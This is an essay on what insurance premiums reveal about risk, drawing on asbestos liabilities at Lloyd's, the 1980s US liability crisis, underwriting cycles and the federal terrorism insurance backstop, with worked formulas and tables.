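The insurers in the nuclear pool knew they were covering something unusual, but liability insurers saw nothing unusual in asbestos. For decades they sold its manufacturers ordinary policies at prices that allowed little or nothing for the diseases it caused. Life insurers had noticed the danger much earlier. Hoffman, a statistician at the life insurer Prudential, reported in *Mortality from Respiratory Diseases in Dusty Trades* (1918) that American and Canadian life insurers generally declined asbestos workers because of the trade's "assumed health-injurious conditions".

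Life insurers turned asbestos workers away on little evidence. Prudential's records for 1907 to 1914 contained only 13 deaths of asbestos workers, three of them from tuberculosis, and Hoffman thought this too few to support a conclusion. His most striking figures came from a British factory inspector, who had found that five workers with consumption died in five years at an asbestos-weaving factory with a staff of under 40. That is at least 25 deaths per 1,000 workers a year, when the rate from consumption among men in England and Wales was 1.6. Five deaths at one factory prove little, but a life insurer could refuse applicants on suspicion, without estimating a probability. Few Americans worked in the trade, so insurers lost almost no business by refusing them. Life insurers kept an interest in the subject. The Home Office Life Underwriters Association (1957) included a presentation on the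 health of asbestos workers in the proceedings of its April meeting, which a plaintiff later used as a court exhibit.

Life insurers and liability insurers covered different events. A life policy pays when the worker dies, whoever is to blame, while a liability policy pays only if the manufacturer owes damages. Until the 1970s, asbestos manufacturers seldom did. Sick workers could usually claim modest compensation from their employer but had little chance of winning a suit against the manufacturer. A liability underwriter who believed everything in Hoffman's report could still have charged asbestos makers very little, and under the law at the time, that price might have been about right.

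### How a policy from 1955 pays a claim from 1980

The manufacturers had occurrence cover, which insures against injuries that happen during the policy year, however much later the victim claims. It works well for sudden injuries, such as a worker being hit by a falling crate, because the claim soon follows and the insurer quickly learns whether it charged enough. Asbestos disease develops much more slowly. Lloyd's Law Reporter's *Durham v BAI (Run Off) Ltd, The Employers' Liability Trigger Litigation* (2010) summarizes medical evidence that mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, may not begin until 40 years after exposure. This made asbestos a long-tail liability, one whose claims arrive years or decades after the insurer sold the policy. An insurer could cover a manufacturer for twenty years, receive hardly any claims and reasonably conclude that the manufacturer was a good customer.

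In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a US federal appeals court ruled for an insulation worker, holding that asbestos manufacturers could be liable for failing to warn of the danger even if the worker did not prove negligence. *Jaffray & Ors v Society of Lloyd's* (2002), an England and Wales Court of Appeal judgment in a fraud suit against the Lloyd's of London insurance market, reports that workers had filed fewer than 1,000 asbestos suits in the US federal courts by 1980. The number of claims had reached about 100,000 by the end of 1988 and about 450,000 by 2000.

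Courts also had to decide which policies should pay. Suppose a worker breathed asbestos from 1950 to 1965 and fell ill in 1978, and the manufacturer had bought a policy with a $1 million limit every year. If the injury happened when the disease appeared, only the 1978 policy covers it. If it happened during exposure, the 16 policies from 1950 to 1965 do. In 1981, one American court chose exposure and another chose the appearance of the disease. A third adopted a "triple trigger", which also counted the years when the disease developed unnoticed, so all 29 policies from 1950 to 1978 would apply. One worker's claim might need only one of them, but thousands of claims could draw on 29 limits instead of one. The Supreme Court declined to review any of the three cases.

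The choice of rule shifted large sums between insurers. In January 1982, Edward Nelson, who had chaired a working party of London underwriters on asbestos, told auditors that insurers had received notice of about 15,000 claims. At 135,000 dollars each, including expenses, these would cost about 2 billion dollars. London insurers would owe 40 percent of that, roughly 810 million dollars, if exposure triggered coverage, but 10 percent, roughly 200 million dollars, if the appearance of the disease did. An underwriter in 1955 who knew the number of future victims could still have been wrong by a factor of four because of a legal question that no court had yet faced.

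### Pricing the same liabilities again

Lloyd's is a market made up of syndicates, each with an underwriter who decides what to insure and at what price. Wealthy individuals called Names supplied the capital. According to *LLM1020*, a page in the British tax authority's manual, Names had unlimited personal liability for their share of a syndicate's losses.

A syndicate normally closed each year's accounts after three years. The Names for that year paid a premium to the Names for a later year, who took over any claims still to come. People with better information than almost anyone outside the market therefore repriced old asbestos liabilities every year. But the same underwriter usually acted for both sides, and a low price let the underwriter report a profit for the closing year. The England and Wales Court of Appeal concluded that many syndicates had set aside too little throughout the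 1970s and 1980s, so new Names took on old claims for inadequate premiums.

Syndicates could also pay another insurer a fixed price to take over their old years, under what the market called a run-off contract. In 1974, Sturge syndicate 210 paid roughly 20 to 25 million dollars to pass on its liabilities from 1969 and earlier, which forecasters expected to reach about 35 million by 1980. If all the claims had fallen due in 1980, the insurer taking them over would have broken even by investing the premium at 6 to 10 percent a year. By 1977 or 1978, the forecast had risen to 90 million dollars, and the insurer would have needed a return of 24 to 28 percent a year on the same schedule. Ralph Rokeby-Johnson, the syndicate's underwriter, blamed asbestos claims, which the forecasters could not study in past records, and said that the original projections were otherwise "remarkably accurate".

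Richard Outhwaite, another Lloyd's underwriter, had much more warning. His syndicates took on old asbestos liabilities through run-off contracts in the early 1980s, and the worst losses fell on the 1982 year. In February 1982, audit firms that handled more than four fifths of Lloyd's syndicate audits wrote to Lloyd's managers about the "impossibility of determining the liability". One auditor noted that insurers had received notice of 15,000 claims and that the maximum number was 11 million. Nelson had told auditors in January to expect about 25,000 claims in total by the mid to late 1980s. In March, he thought 50,000 new claims over ten years was realistic, but both forecasts were far too low.

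According to a summary of a 1995 appeal, *Caudle and Others v Sharp; Grove v Sharp*, Outhwaite wrote 32 of these contracts without properly assessing the risk. His Names sued for negligence. Mitchell recounts in *Subrogation and Insurance Law* that 987 of them settled in March 1992 for 116 million pounds. Of this, 80 million pounds was for money the syndicate had already demanded from them to pay claims, mostly for 1982. The settlement understates what the contracts cost, because it was a compromise and covered only those Names.

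The syndicates that bought these contracts may have understood their liabilities better than Outhwaite did. Some people at Lloyd's suspected that members of the asbestos working party had used inside information to get rid of their own claims, but investigators in 1989 did not substantiate this. Even without misconduct, the contracts could have been badly underpriced, because a syndicate that expects terrible claims is especially keen to pass them on, which makes the winner's curse worse. Good access to information did not always prevent losses. Stephen Merrett sat on the governing committee of Lloyd's in 1981 and 1982, and The Independent reports that his syndicate lost money on 11 run-off contracts, largely for asbestos and pollution.

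### The collapse at Lloyd's

In 1991, Lloyd's announced its first loss in more than 20 years. The loss was for 1988, because the market's accounts ran three years behind (Los Angeles Times, 1991). FindLaw's *The Lloyd's Reconstruction And Renewal* puts the total loss for 1988 to 1992 at about 8 billion pounds and attributes it largely to asbestos, pollution and a reinsurance spiral. In the spiral, syndicates had insured one another against catastrophes, so the same losses kept returning to the market.

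Many Names stopped underwriting or refused to pay, and their unpaid debts weakened Lloyd's. In 1996, thousands of them accepted a settlement. According to Time's *Lloyd's Of London Falling Down*, the settlement created a reinsurance company, Equitas, to take over all the market's pre-1993 obligations, and reduced and capped the debts of Names who agreed to pay. Those who refused sued Lloyd's for fraud, alleging that its leaders had hidden the asbestos losses while recruiting new members to share them. Insurance Times reports that the trial judge rejected this and called the growth in claims a "startling and unforeseen development". The Names lost their appeal.

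Asbestos is a partial exception to the argument that insurers estimate risk carefully because they lose money when they are wrong. The Names, who had everything they owned at stake, did not set the prices. Many of the Names in the fraud case had joined between 1977 and 1987, decades after their syndicates sold the policies that ruined them. The underwriters who had priced those policies had often retired.

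### Ignorance, law and the wish to sell

Insurers originally charged too little for asbestos cover, partly because underwriters knew too little about the disease and partly because the law changed after the policies were sold. Underwriters also had reasons to sell cheaply, since their profits came long before the claims. These causes are hard to separate for the 1950s, but later estimates by people who weren't selling policies help show how much of the underpricing came from ignorance.

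Equitas existed only to handle old claims, so it had no reason to charge too little to win customers. Yet it once had to set aside another £399 million for asbestos after a review identified policies it had not recognized as exposed, according to The Independent's *Equitas sets aside extra £399m to deal with asbestos claims*. AM Best, which rates insurers, also underestimated the losses. It raised its estimate of the eventual cost to American property and casualty insurers from $75 billion to $85 billion (Claims Journal, 2012), and four years later to $100 billion (Insurance Journal, 2016). The estimate rose by a third about forty years after *Borel*, when insurers had an enormous record of claims to study. AM Best's *Best's Special Report*, from December 2025, kept the estimate at $100 billion, although Risk & Insurance's *A&E Reserves Continue Steady Decline, Even As Asbestos Losses Surge*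 (2025) notes that new asbestos losses had risen sharply in 2024.

Honest estimates could evidently be far too low, but commercial pressure made the problem worse at Lloyd's. In September 1980, Charles Skey, a member of both its governing committee and the asbestos working party, wrote a memorandum on long-tail American business. Competition was driving premiums down, and he asked how anyone could price such contracts without knowing the record for 10 or even 20 years. "The easy (and maybe correct) answer is to say you can't," he wrote, and to stop selling the cover. He worried that other London insurers would do the same and the whole market would suffer. The memorandum suggests that some underwriters kept quoting prices after they began to doubt that a sound price existed.

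Interest on the premiums made it easier to keep selling cover too cheaply. In its accounts for 1976 to 1980, Lloyd's lost money on general liability underwriting every year, a total of 197 million pounds. But it earned 273 million pounds from investing the funds it held for that business, so the business still appeared profitable. An underwriter could point to those profits for years before the asbestos claims arrived.

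Investment income also weakens the ceiling that a premium puts on an insurer's estimate of risk. At 8 percent a year, an insurer needs only about 100,000 dollars today to pay a claim of 1 million in 30 years. Ignoring expenses, it could therefore charge 100,000 dollars for a policy with a limit of 1 million even if it were certain to pay the full limit, though an outsider might infer from the price that it sees at most a 10 percent chance of doing so. An outsider can rely on the ceiling only if claims arrive soon, or can correct for the delay if they know its length and the interest rate.

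### Policies that pay only for this year's claims

Occurrence cover makes it very hard for an insurer to close its books on old policies. *Royal & Sun Alliance Insurance Limited & Ors v Equitas Insurance Limited*, a 2025 High Court case, concerned reinsurance policies that ran from 1981 to 1985. Insurers responded to such late claims by selling more claims-made policies, which pay only for claims that victims bring during the policy year, especially in American commercial insurance during the hard market of the mid-1980s. Insurers also began to exclude asbestos by name, as some now exclude AI.

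A claims-made policy changes what the premium measures. Let *h(s)* be the eventual cost of the harm that a company sets in motion in year *s*, and let *g(k)* be the share of that cost that victims claim *k* years later. If injury counts from exposure, and leaving out interest and policy limits, the insurer's expected loss on a policy for year *t* is

$$
\text{occurrence: } h(t), \qquad \text{claims-made: } \sum_{k \ge 0} g(k)\,h(t-k).
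$$

Suppose a factory exposes its workers to a harmful dust for 40 years and then stops. Each year of exposure leads to $20 million of claims, which arrive at $1 million a year from 20 through 39 years after the exposure.

| Year | Is the factory using the dust? | Expected loss, occurrence policy (millions of dollars) | Expected loss, claims-made policy (millions of dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 20 | 0 |
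| 20 | Yes | 20 | 0 |
| 30 | Yes | 20 | 10 |
| 40 | Yes | 20 | 20 |
| 41 | No | 0 | 20 |
| 60 | No | 0 | 20 |
| 70 | No | 0 | 10 |

For the first 20 years, when a warning would be most useful, the premium for a correctly priced claims-made policy includes nothing for the asbestos dust. In year 41 the factory is safe, but the policy is at its most expensive. If the harm and the claim come in the same year, as they usually do after an explosion, a claims-made policy and an occurrence policy cost about the same.

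The occurrence column is calculated as if the insurer could foresee claims up to 39 years ahead, which the insurers of asbestos makers could not do. Their actual premiums gave no more warning than claims-made premiums would have. A claims-made insurer's estimate is likely to be more accurate, because next year's claims usually resemble this year's and the insurer can correct its price at the next renewal. However, that estimate leaves out most of the harm that the company is causing now.

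An insurer that sells claims-made cover also has less reason to look for slow harm. If it discovered in year 10 that asbestos dust was dangerous, it could go on selling cover for another ten years without charging for the danger, then refuse to renew before the first claim arrived.

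## The liability crisis of the 1980s: prices that moved without risk

In 1985 and 1986, the price of liability insurance multiplied for American companies, towns and doctors, and some could not buy it at all. General liability premiums had barely grown in the early 1980s. They then rose by more than 70 percent a year for two years, nearly tripling the total, according to *Price, Financial Quality, and Capital Flows in Insurance Markets* (Cummins and Danzon, 1997). One influential explanation is that insurers had run short of capital, partly because of asbestos and other unexpected claims on old policies. If so, a premium can triple even when the customer poses no more risk than before.

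Time's *Insurance Shock* reported annual premium increases of 50, 100 and even 1,000 percent, and listed doctors, tavern keepers, high schools and bowling alleys among those affected. In March 1986, Time's *Sorry, Your Policy Is Canceled* reported that the liability cover of Hartford, Connecticut, fell from 31 million dollars to 4 million while the city's total premiums rose 20 percent, to 1.8 million. If those premiums were all for liability cover, the price per dollar of cover rose about ninefold. Some insurers stopped covering day-care centres at any price, because they had no way to estimate what a jury might award the parents of an abused child.

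A later survey, *Liability Insurance* (1988) by GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, found fewer shortages. Most large organisations in the survey had kept their cover throughout, although its cost doubled from 0.3 to 0.6 percent of their receipts. Environmental liability was the main exception, as nearly three quarters of the large organisations needed primary cover for it and could not buy it. GAO acknowledged that its sample could have missed pockets of severe trouble.

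The increases differed greatly between customers and between layers. The median increase in 1986 for primary general liability cover, which pays first, was 14 percent for small businesses and 54 percent for large organisations. Large organisations paid 214 percent more for the excess layers above it. Growing court awards could have produced this pattern. If a large award rises from 9 million to 13.5 million dollars, a primary policy with a limit of 10 million pays 11 percent more, while the policy above it pays 3.5 million instead of nothing. But a capital shortage would also raise excess prices most, because excess cover ties up the most capital for each dollar of expected claims.

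### How a capital shortage raises prices

Insurance alternates between soft markets, when cover is cheap and plentiful, and hard markets, when it is expensive and scarce. Insurers call this the underwriting cycle. Winter (1991), in *The Liability Insurance Market*, describes it as the dominant feature of American liability insurance over the preceding decades and says its swings seemed to be getting larger.

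In the capital-shortage explanation, a hard market begins when heavy claims or poor investment returns reduce the capital insurers hold in reserve. In 1984, American property and casualty insurers lost 3.8 billion dollars before tax, even after counting investment income. With less capital, insurers offer less cover, and customers bid up the price of what remains. The high prices bring profits, which rebuild insurers' capital and attract new investors. Insurers then compete for customers again, and prices fall.

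If investors replaced the lost capital at once, prices would hardly move. Old claims are one reason they delay. Suppose an insurer has 80 million dollars to meet old claims of 100 million. If investors add 20 million, all of it goes to the old policyholders, so they will invest only if they expect new policies to earn enough to make up for that loss. Gron and Lucas, in *External Financing and Insurance Cycles*, found that insurers did issue more shares and debt after losing capital, but the sums were small compared with the losses, and insurers mostly waited to rebuild from their own profits.

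An example shows how far the price can move while the risk stays the same. Suppose insurers can sell $5 of limits for each dollar of capital, and expected claims are always 1 percent of the limits sold. Customers spend a fixed $200 million a year on cover, so they buy less when the price rises. The example ignores expenses and investment income.

| | Insurers' capital | Limits sold | Expected loss, share of limit | Premium, share of limit | Expected profit on capital |
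|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 2 billion | 10 billion | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| After heavy losses | 1 billion | 5 billion | 1% | 4% | 15% |
| Partly recovered | 1.5 billion | 7.5 billion | 1% | 2.7% | 8.3% |
| Too much capital | 3 billion | 15 billion | 1% | 1.3% | 1.7% |

When capacity halves, the premium doubles. An outsider who assumed, based on normal years, that expected claims are half the premium would conclude that the danger had doubled too. From the last row, they would conclude that it had fallen by a third.

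Customers in the example spend the same total whatever the price, but total premiums nearly tripled between 1984 and 1986. A shortage alone could have caused that only if customers cut back very little as prices rose sharply. That is possible for cover that a business cannot operate without, but growing claims would also have raised total premiums.

### Testing the explanation

Economists can test the theory because it predicts that insurers' margins will be high when capital is low. The main alternative assumes that capital moves freely, so it predicts no systematic link between margins and capital (Gron, 1994, *Capacity Constraints and Cycles in Property-Casualty Insurance Markets*). *Evidence of Capacity Constraints in Insurance Markets* (Gron, 1994) used industry figures for 1949 to 1990 and found that margins grew faster when capacity was low.

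That result fits the crisis less well. Cummins and Danzon point out that Gron's work supports the theory for lines such as fire insurance, where insurers pay claims quickly, but not for general liability, the line the crisis hit hardest. In a 1994 study, Winter found the predicted relationship in earlier decades, but found that in the 1980s higher capital went with higher prices.

Cummins and Danzon's own test used 405 yearly observations of individual insurers from 1980 to 1988. They defined the price as the premium, minus expenses and policyholder dividends, divided by the present value of expected claims. This measures the markup, so the price doesn't change when premiums rise in proportion to expected claims. The markup fell sharply between 1982 and 1984, recovered in 1985 and 1986, and ended only slightly above its usual level. They concluded that higher expected claims and lower interest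 rates had caused most of the rise in premiums, and that capital shortages did not appear to play a significant role.

General liability losses, which include upward revisions for old policies, more than tripled between 1983 and 1987. These figures depend heavily on insurers' forecasts of claims they had not yet paid. Critics at the time accused the industry of exaggerating its losses, and if they were right, the true markup was higher than Cummins and Danzon calculated. But payments caught up with the forecasts in 1987 and 1988, which suggests insurers had not exaggerated much.

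As with asbestos, interest earned before claims fall due allows a lower premium. For general liability as a whole, the average wait is about five years. In the simplest version of Cummins and Danzon's model, with perfect competition, the price today of one dollar of promised claims is

$$
p = e^{-rt} - b ,
$$

where *r* is the interest rate less the expected growth in the cost of claims, *t* is the time until payment and *b* is the value of the insurer's option to default. If *t* is five years, a fall of five percentage points in *r* raises the first term by 28 percent. *b* also affects the price, since a policy from an insurer that might fail is worth less to the customer. In the data, insurers with more capital relative to their liabilities did charge more. A low premium can therefore reflect doubts about the insurer as well as confidence in the customer.

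The crisis is a weaker example of prices moving without risk than its reputation suggests, because much of the increase in premiums seems to have reflected real growth in claims. But premiums hardly moved in the early 1980s, then rose in two years by enough to cover several years of that growth. *The Dimensions of the Product Liability Crisis* similarly argues that high interest rates had partly hidden the rising cost of litigation in manufacturers' cover. Anyone watching premiums for a warning would have received it late, and might have mistaken a gradual rise in risk for a sudden one.

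Medical malpractice insurance offers a clearer case of prices diverging from losses. Peters (2022) found that doctors' premiums were rising although the total paid to settle claims was 36 percent below its 2002 peak. He attributes the increase to the underwriting cycle, not to more lawsuits. Insurers had held prices down to win customers in the soft market, their profits had fallen, and they were raising prices to recover.

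### Unpredictable courts

Claims were becoming more expensive and harder to predict. Yale law professor George Priest argued in 1987 that expanding liability had broken up the pools of customers across which insurers spread risk. When an insurer cannot tell safe customers from dangerous ones, it charges both the same price, based on their average risk. If possible awards become larger and more varied, that price rises and the safest customers leave to insure themselves. The remaining customers are riskier on average, so the price has to rise again. In the worst case, this continues until no price attracts enough customers to cover the claims.

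This may explain the missing cover better than a capital shortage does. Cummins and Danzon did not use their model to explain the shortages, which they thought were more likely caused by uncertainty about liability rules and unequal information between insurers and customers. *The Causes of the Insurance Crisis* likewise treats the legal climate as the principal long-term cause, though it finds no single explanation sufficient. But the shortages were brief. In January 1987, *The Liability Insurance Crisis* (Gattuso, 1987) observed that the issue seemed to have disappeared from public debate within half a year. The law had probably not become predictable in that time, so insurers' improved finances presumably helped end the shortages.

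When insurers refuse to sell, there is no premium to observe. A record of the premiums day-care centres paid in 1986 would leave out the centres whose insurers had given up estimating the risk.

### Who offers the lowest price

The winner's curse can also push prices too low in soft markets, because it grows with the number of insurers competing for a customer and with the spread of their estimates.

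Suppose *n* insurers make independent, normally distributed estimates of an expected loss *L*. The estimates are right on average and have a standard deviation of *s*. The lowest estimate then has an average of

$$
E[\text{lowest estimate}] = L - c_n s ,
$$

where *c* is about 0.56 for two insurers and 1.54 for ten. If *s* is 10 percent of *L*, the lowest of ten estimates is on average 15 percent too low, and the insurers can correct for this by adding 18 percent to their estimates. If *s* is 30 percent, the lowest estimate is on average 46 percent too low, and the necessary margin is 86 percent. With only two insurers, a margin of 20 percent would be enough. An insurer that learned its margin when it had one competitor will therefore lose money when eight more arrive, as they may do in a soft market.

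The evidence that this happened before the 1980s crisis is weak. *Price Cutting in Liability Insurance Markets* (Harrington and Danzon, 1994) compared two reasons why some insurers might have charged too little. They might have had worse information than their competitors, which produces a winner's curse. Or they might have been close to failure and had little to lose, since their owners would keep the profit if claims were low and leave most of the losses to others if claims were high. In either case, insurers that charged too little should later have raised their estimates of claims by more than their competitors did. The paper examined these revisions alongside the growth of each insurer's premiums, and the results fitted the second reason but not the first. *Crises in medical malpractice insurance* (Harrington, Danzon and Epstein) extended the work to malpractice cover and summarised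 earlier evidence that some insurers had also cut general liability prices too far in the mid-to-late 1990s.

The insurer with the lowest price may therefore be the one that least expects to pay for its mistakes. Harrington and Danzon also found large forecast errors across the whole industry, and comparing quotes cannot reveal an error that all insurers share.

### The market in late 2026

Most commercial insurance is in a soft market in late 2026. The broker Marsh found that commercial rates worldwide fell by 5 percent in the third quarter, the ninth quarterly fall in a row (Hemenway, 2026, *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization*). Property rates fell by 10 percent. Rates rose only for casualty insurance, which is mostly liability cover. They increased by 1 percent because of litigation and large settlements in the United States.

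American liability premiums had been rising much faster. Insurance Journal's *Q4 Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 4%, in 6th Quarterly Decline* (2026) reports that casualty rates in the United States rose by 9 percent in the last quarter of 2025, and that rates for umbrella and excess cover, the layers above a primary policy, rose by 19 percent. Hemenway's *Commercial Property Premium Decreases of 6.2% Drive Overall Soft Q3* (2026) reports a survey of American brokers for the third quarter of 2026, which found increases of no more than 3.1 percent for general liability and umbrella cover. The surveys cover different customers, so they don't show exactly how much the increases have slowed, but Insurance Business' *Large property rates fall 14.5%* (2026) also reports signs that increases for excess liability cover are peaking.

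Prices may be rising more slowly, but Verisk's *U.S. PC Insurers Post Strong Underwriting Gains Through First Half of 2026* (2026) reports that commercial liability losses continued to worsen in the first half of the year, with excess and umbrella cover among the lines under pressure. Price increases are probably slowing despite these losses because capital is plentiful. S&P Global Ratings' *Global Reinsurance Sector View 2026* (2026) describes record capital adequacy among reinsurers and expects downward pressure on reinsurance prices to continue through 2027. An insurer quoting for a frontier developer now would probably charge less than it would have in 1986 for a risk it judged equally large.

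### Comparing companies within one year

If the cycle affects every customer in the same way, comparing prices from a single year should remove it. Let *L* be a customer's expected loss and *P* its premium, and suppose that an insurer sets prices for customers *i* and *j* by the same rule:

$$
P_i = mL_i + k, \qquad P_i - P_j = m(L_i - L_j) .
$$

Here, *k* covers costs that are the same for both customers, and *m* is a markup that multiplies expected claims. It is at least 1 if the insurer is not selling at a loss. Both *k* and *m* change with the cycle. Subtracting one premium from the other removes *k*, and because *m* is positive, the customer with the higher premium must have the higher expected loss. But *m* is still unknown, so the level of risk can't be calculated from the premiums.

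The insurer in the earlier example quotes 4 percent to one frontier developer and 8 percent to another. Suppose each layer is 100 million dollars. The table shows three sets of beliefs that would produce those quotes.

| Markup *m* | Common cost *k* (millions) | First developer's expected loss (millions) | Second developer's expected loss (millions) | Second divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
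| 1 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 9 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

In every row, the insurer considers the second developer more dangerous, but the factor could be 2.3 or 9. Quotes from a second year with a different *m* and *k* would help determine the factor only if the developers' risks had stayed the same.

Even ranking risks by premium requires similar policies from the same insurer. In 1986, the median price of excess cover for large organisations rose four times as much as that of primary cover, so *m* and *k* clearly differed between layers. Location can matter too. Traczynski and colleagues found that the ratio of malpractice premiums to direct costs varied widely between American states at the same time, and that insurers did not fully adjust to changes in costs even over long periods. In states that had newly capped damages, insurers kept charging apparently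 excessive prices for a sustained period. A ranking of doctors from different states by premium would therefore partly reflect differences between the states' insurance markets.

A ranking of developers by premium could still help a customer or regulator choose between them, but it would not reveal a change that affected all of them. If every frontier developer became ten times as dangerous in a year, the order could stay the same. All their premiums would probably rise, but they would also rise in a hard market, even if the risk had not changed.

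An outsider could try to correct for this by subtracting the average increase in other kinds of insurance. In 1985 and 1986, premiums outside general liability grew by about 19 percent a year, compared with more than 70 percent for general liability. The subtraction would have left most of the jump unexplained, and the remainder would still have combined growth in claims, lower interest rates and the recovery of markups that had been too low.

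## Terrorism: prices under a government backstop

Until September 2001, American insurers covered businesses against terrorism without charging for it. Standard commercial policies included the cover (Hemenway 2026, *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization*). Most policies had no clause excluding terrorism. Insurers call this silent cover, because the policy neither names nor excludes the risk.

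Insurers had never calculated that price. As an estimate, it would have implied that terrorism was impossible, and they knew it wasn't, because terrorists had bombed the World Trade Center in 1993. Trout, citing a 2011 study by Erwann Michel-Kerjan and Paul Raschky, reports that earlier attacks costing hundreds of millions of dollars, in the United States and elsewhere, had drawn no significant reaction from American insurers.

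The attacks of 11 September 2001 did about 80 billion dollars of damage, of which insurers paid 32.5 billion. At the time, no event had cost them more. The insured loss was about 59 billion dollars in 2024 prices, and reinsurers bore about two thirds of it, according to the US Treasury's Federal Insurance Office (*Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program*, 2026). Reinsurers then began to exclude terrorism from their contracts, and insurers that could no longer pass on the risk did the same. Within months, terrorism cover, which had been free, became very hard to buy. Trout reports that the price of each dollar of cover for Chicago's O'Hare airport rose more than 275-fold.

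The danger to O'Hare had probably not grown 275-fold since the summer, because the attackers were already preparing when the cover was still free. Insurers had changed their minds about the danger and had less capital left to cover it. The old price was clearly too low, and the new one may have been too high, but we can't tell from the price alone.

### The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act

Lenders would not finance large buildings without terrorism cover, so the exclusions put construction projects on hold, according to Insurance Journal's *Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Introduced in Senate Committee* (2026). Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. It created a government backstop, a public promise to pay part or all of the losses above a set level.

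Under the Act, insurers must offer terrorism cover in most kinds of commercial property and liability insurance, on much the same terms as the rest of the policy. The Act does not set a price, and customers may decline. After an attack, the Treasury Secretary decides whether to certify it as terrorism, which requires losses of at least $5 million. The government pays nothing until the industry's insured losses from certified attacks pass $200 million in a year. Each insurer must also bear a deductible equal to 20 percent of its previous year's premiums in the covered lines. The government pays 80 percent of an insurer's losses above its deductible, and the insurer pays the other 20 percent. Once total insured losses reach $100 billion in a year, the government pays nothing more, and neither does an insurer that has met its deductible.

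Insurers pay nothing in advance for the government backstop. The government recovers its money afterwards through surcharges on every policy in the covered lines, including those of customers who declined terrorism cover. If the industry's own payments stay below a threshold, set at 58.7 billion dollars for 2026, the Treasury has to collect 140 percent of what it spent. Above the threshold, it can choose whether to recover the money. A bakery in Vermont could therefore help repay the cost of an attack in Manhattan, whereas the payments collected after a nuclear accident under the Price-Anderson Act come from reactor operators, whose industry creates the risk.

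The programme expires on 31 December 2027 unless Congress renews it. The House of Representatives voted 373 to 15 in June 2026 to extend it (*US House Passes Bill to Reauthorize Terrorism Risk Insurance Program*, 2026). The Senate passed its own bill by unanimous consent on 28 September (Hemenway, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*, 2026). Both bills would add seven years. At the end of September, the two chambers still had to settle differences over key thresholds (Rosanes, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*, 2026). The version a House committee approved in January would double a $5 million threshold starting in 2029. Roundtable Weekly's *House Financial Services Committee Advances Long-Term TRIA Reauthorization Legislation* (2026) calls this threshold the programme's trigger, but the figure matches the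 minimum loss for certification. Neither bill, as introduced, changed how insurers and the government divide a loss.

### The part of a loss that insurers need not price

Suppose an insurer earned 5 billion dollars of premiums in the covered lines last year, so its deductible *d* is 1 billion. If an attack costs it *x*, and the industry's total loss is between 200 million and 100 billion dollars, then

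$$
\text{insurer pays} = \min(x, d) + 0.2\,\max(x-d,\,0), \qquad \text{government pays} = 0.8\,\max(x-d,\,0).
$$

| Insurer's claims from the attack (billions of dollars) | Insurer pays | Government pays, so the insurer need not price it | Government's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 40% |
| 6 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 67% |
| 11 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 73% |

With *m* as the most the insurer's policies could owe, the formula for a layer's expected loss becomes

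$$
E[\text{insurer's loss}] = \int_{0}^{d} P(X > x)\,dx + 0.2\int_{d}^{m} P(X > x)\,dx .
$$

The insurer pays only 20 cents of each dollar of loss above the deductible. Suppose it sees a 1 percent chance each year of an attack that leads to 1 billion dollars in claims and a 0.1 percent chance of one that leads to 6 billion. Without the backstop, its expected loss is 10 million dollars from the smaller attack plus 6 million from the larger, or 16 million. With the backstop, the larger attack costs it only 2 billion, so its expected loss is 12 million. If the chance of the larger attack tripled, the expected loss would rise by 75 percent without the backstop, to 28 million dollars, but by only 33 percent with it, to 16 million. An outsider watching the premium would see less than half of the increase.

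Terrorism insurance premiums do not reflect losses above the 100 billion dollar cap. The Federal Insurance Office cites one modelling firm's estimates of up to 625 billion dollars in losses from a nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological attack. More than four fifths of a 625 billion dollar loss would have no designated payer.

The backstop affects some insurers much more than others. Each year, the Treasury asks insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical attack. For an attack in Newark, New Jersey, large American insurers expected to pay about 560 million dollars, all of it within their deductibles, so they had reason to price the whole loss. Captives, which are insurance companies owned by the firms they insure, expected to lose 408 million dollars, but the government would have covered two thirds of that because captives collect few premiums and so have low deductibles.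 In a larger attack, on data centres in Ashburn, Virginia, the government would pay 48 percent of the captives' losses and 26 percent of the large insurers'. Two insurers that agree on the risk to a building could therefore charge different prices to insure it.

### What businesses pay

Weighted by premium, about 31 percent of policies that include terrorism cover alongside other risks charge nothing for it. Where insurers do charge, terrorism cover averaged between 2.3 and 2.8 percent of the total premium from 2023 to 2025. Insurers other than captives have earned about 64.1 billion dollars for terrorism cover since 2003. *House Passes Congressman Flood’s Terrorism Risk Insurance Reauthorization Bill* (Office of Congressman Mike Flood, 2026) notes that the government backstop has never had to pay a claim.

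Insurers often quote the charge as a percentage of the whole premium, so it also depends on risks unrelated to terrorism. If a run of hurricanes doubles the price of a property policy, a 2.5 percent terrorism charge doubles in dollars too. This makes the steady percentage hard to interpret. The price of terrorism cover for property has fallen by about 80 percent over the programme's life, according to comments the broker Aon sent to the Treasury. Meanwhile, successive renewals of the Act and growing premiums have moved more of the potential loss from the government to insurers, which on its own should have raised the price. The price may have fallen because insurers came to think attacks less likely, or because their capital and confidence recovered.

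The backstop also makes a premium less reliable as an upper limit on the insurer's estimate of risk. In 2025, large American insurers charged 20 dollars for each million dollars of terrorism cover inside an ordinary policy. An insurer that had to pay the whole claim could break even at that price only if the chance of a total loss were at most 1 in 50,000 a year. But an insurer past its deductible pays only a fifth of each further claim, so it could break even at 1 in 10,000. Where insurers charge nothing, the premium gives no meaningful limit, since nobody believes the probability is zero.

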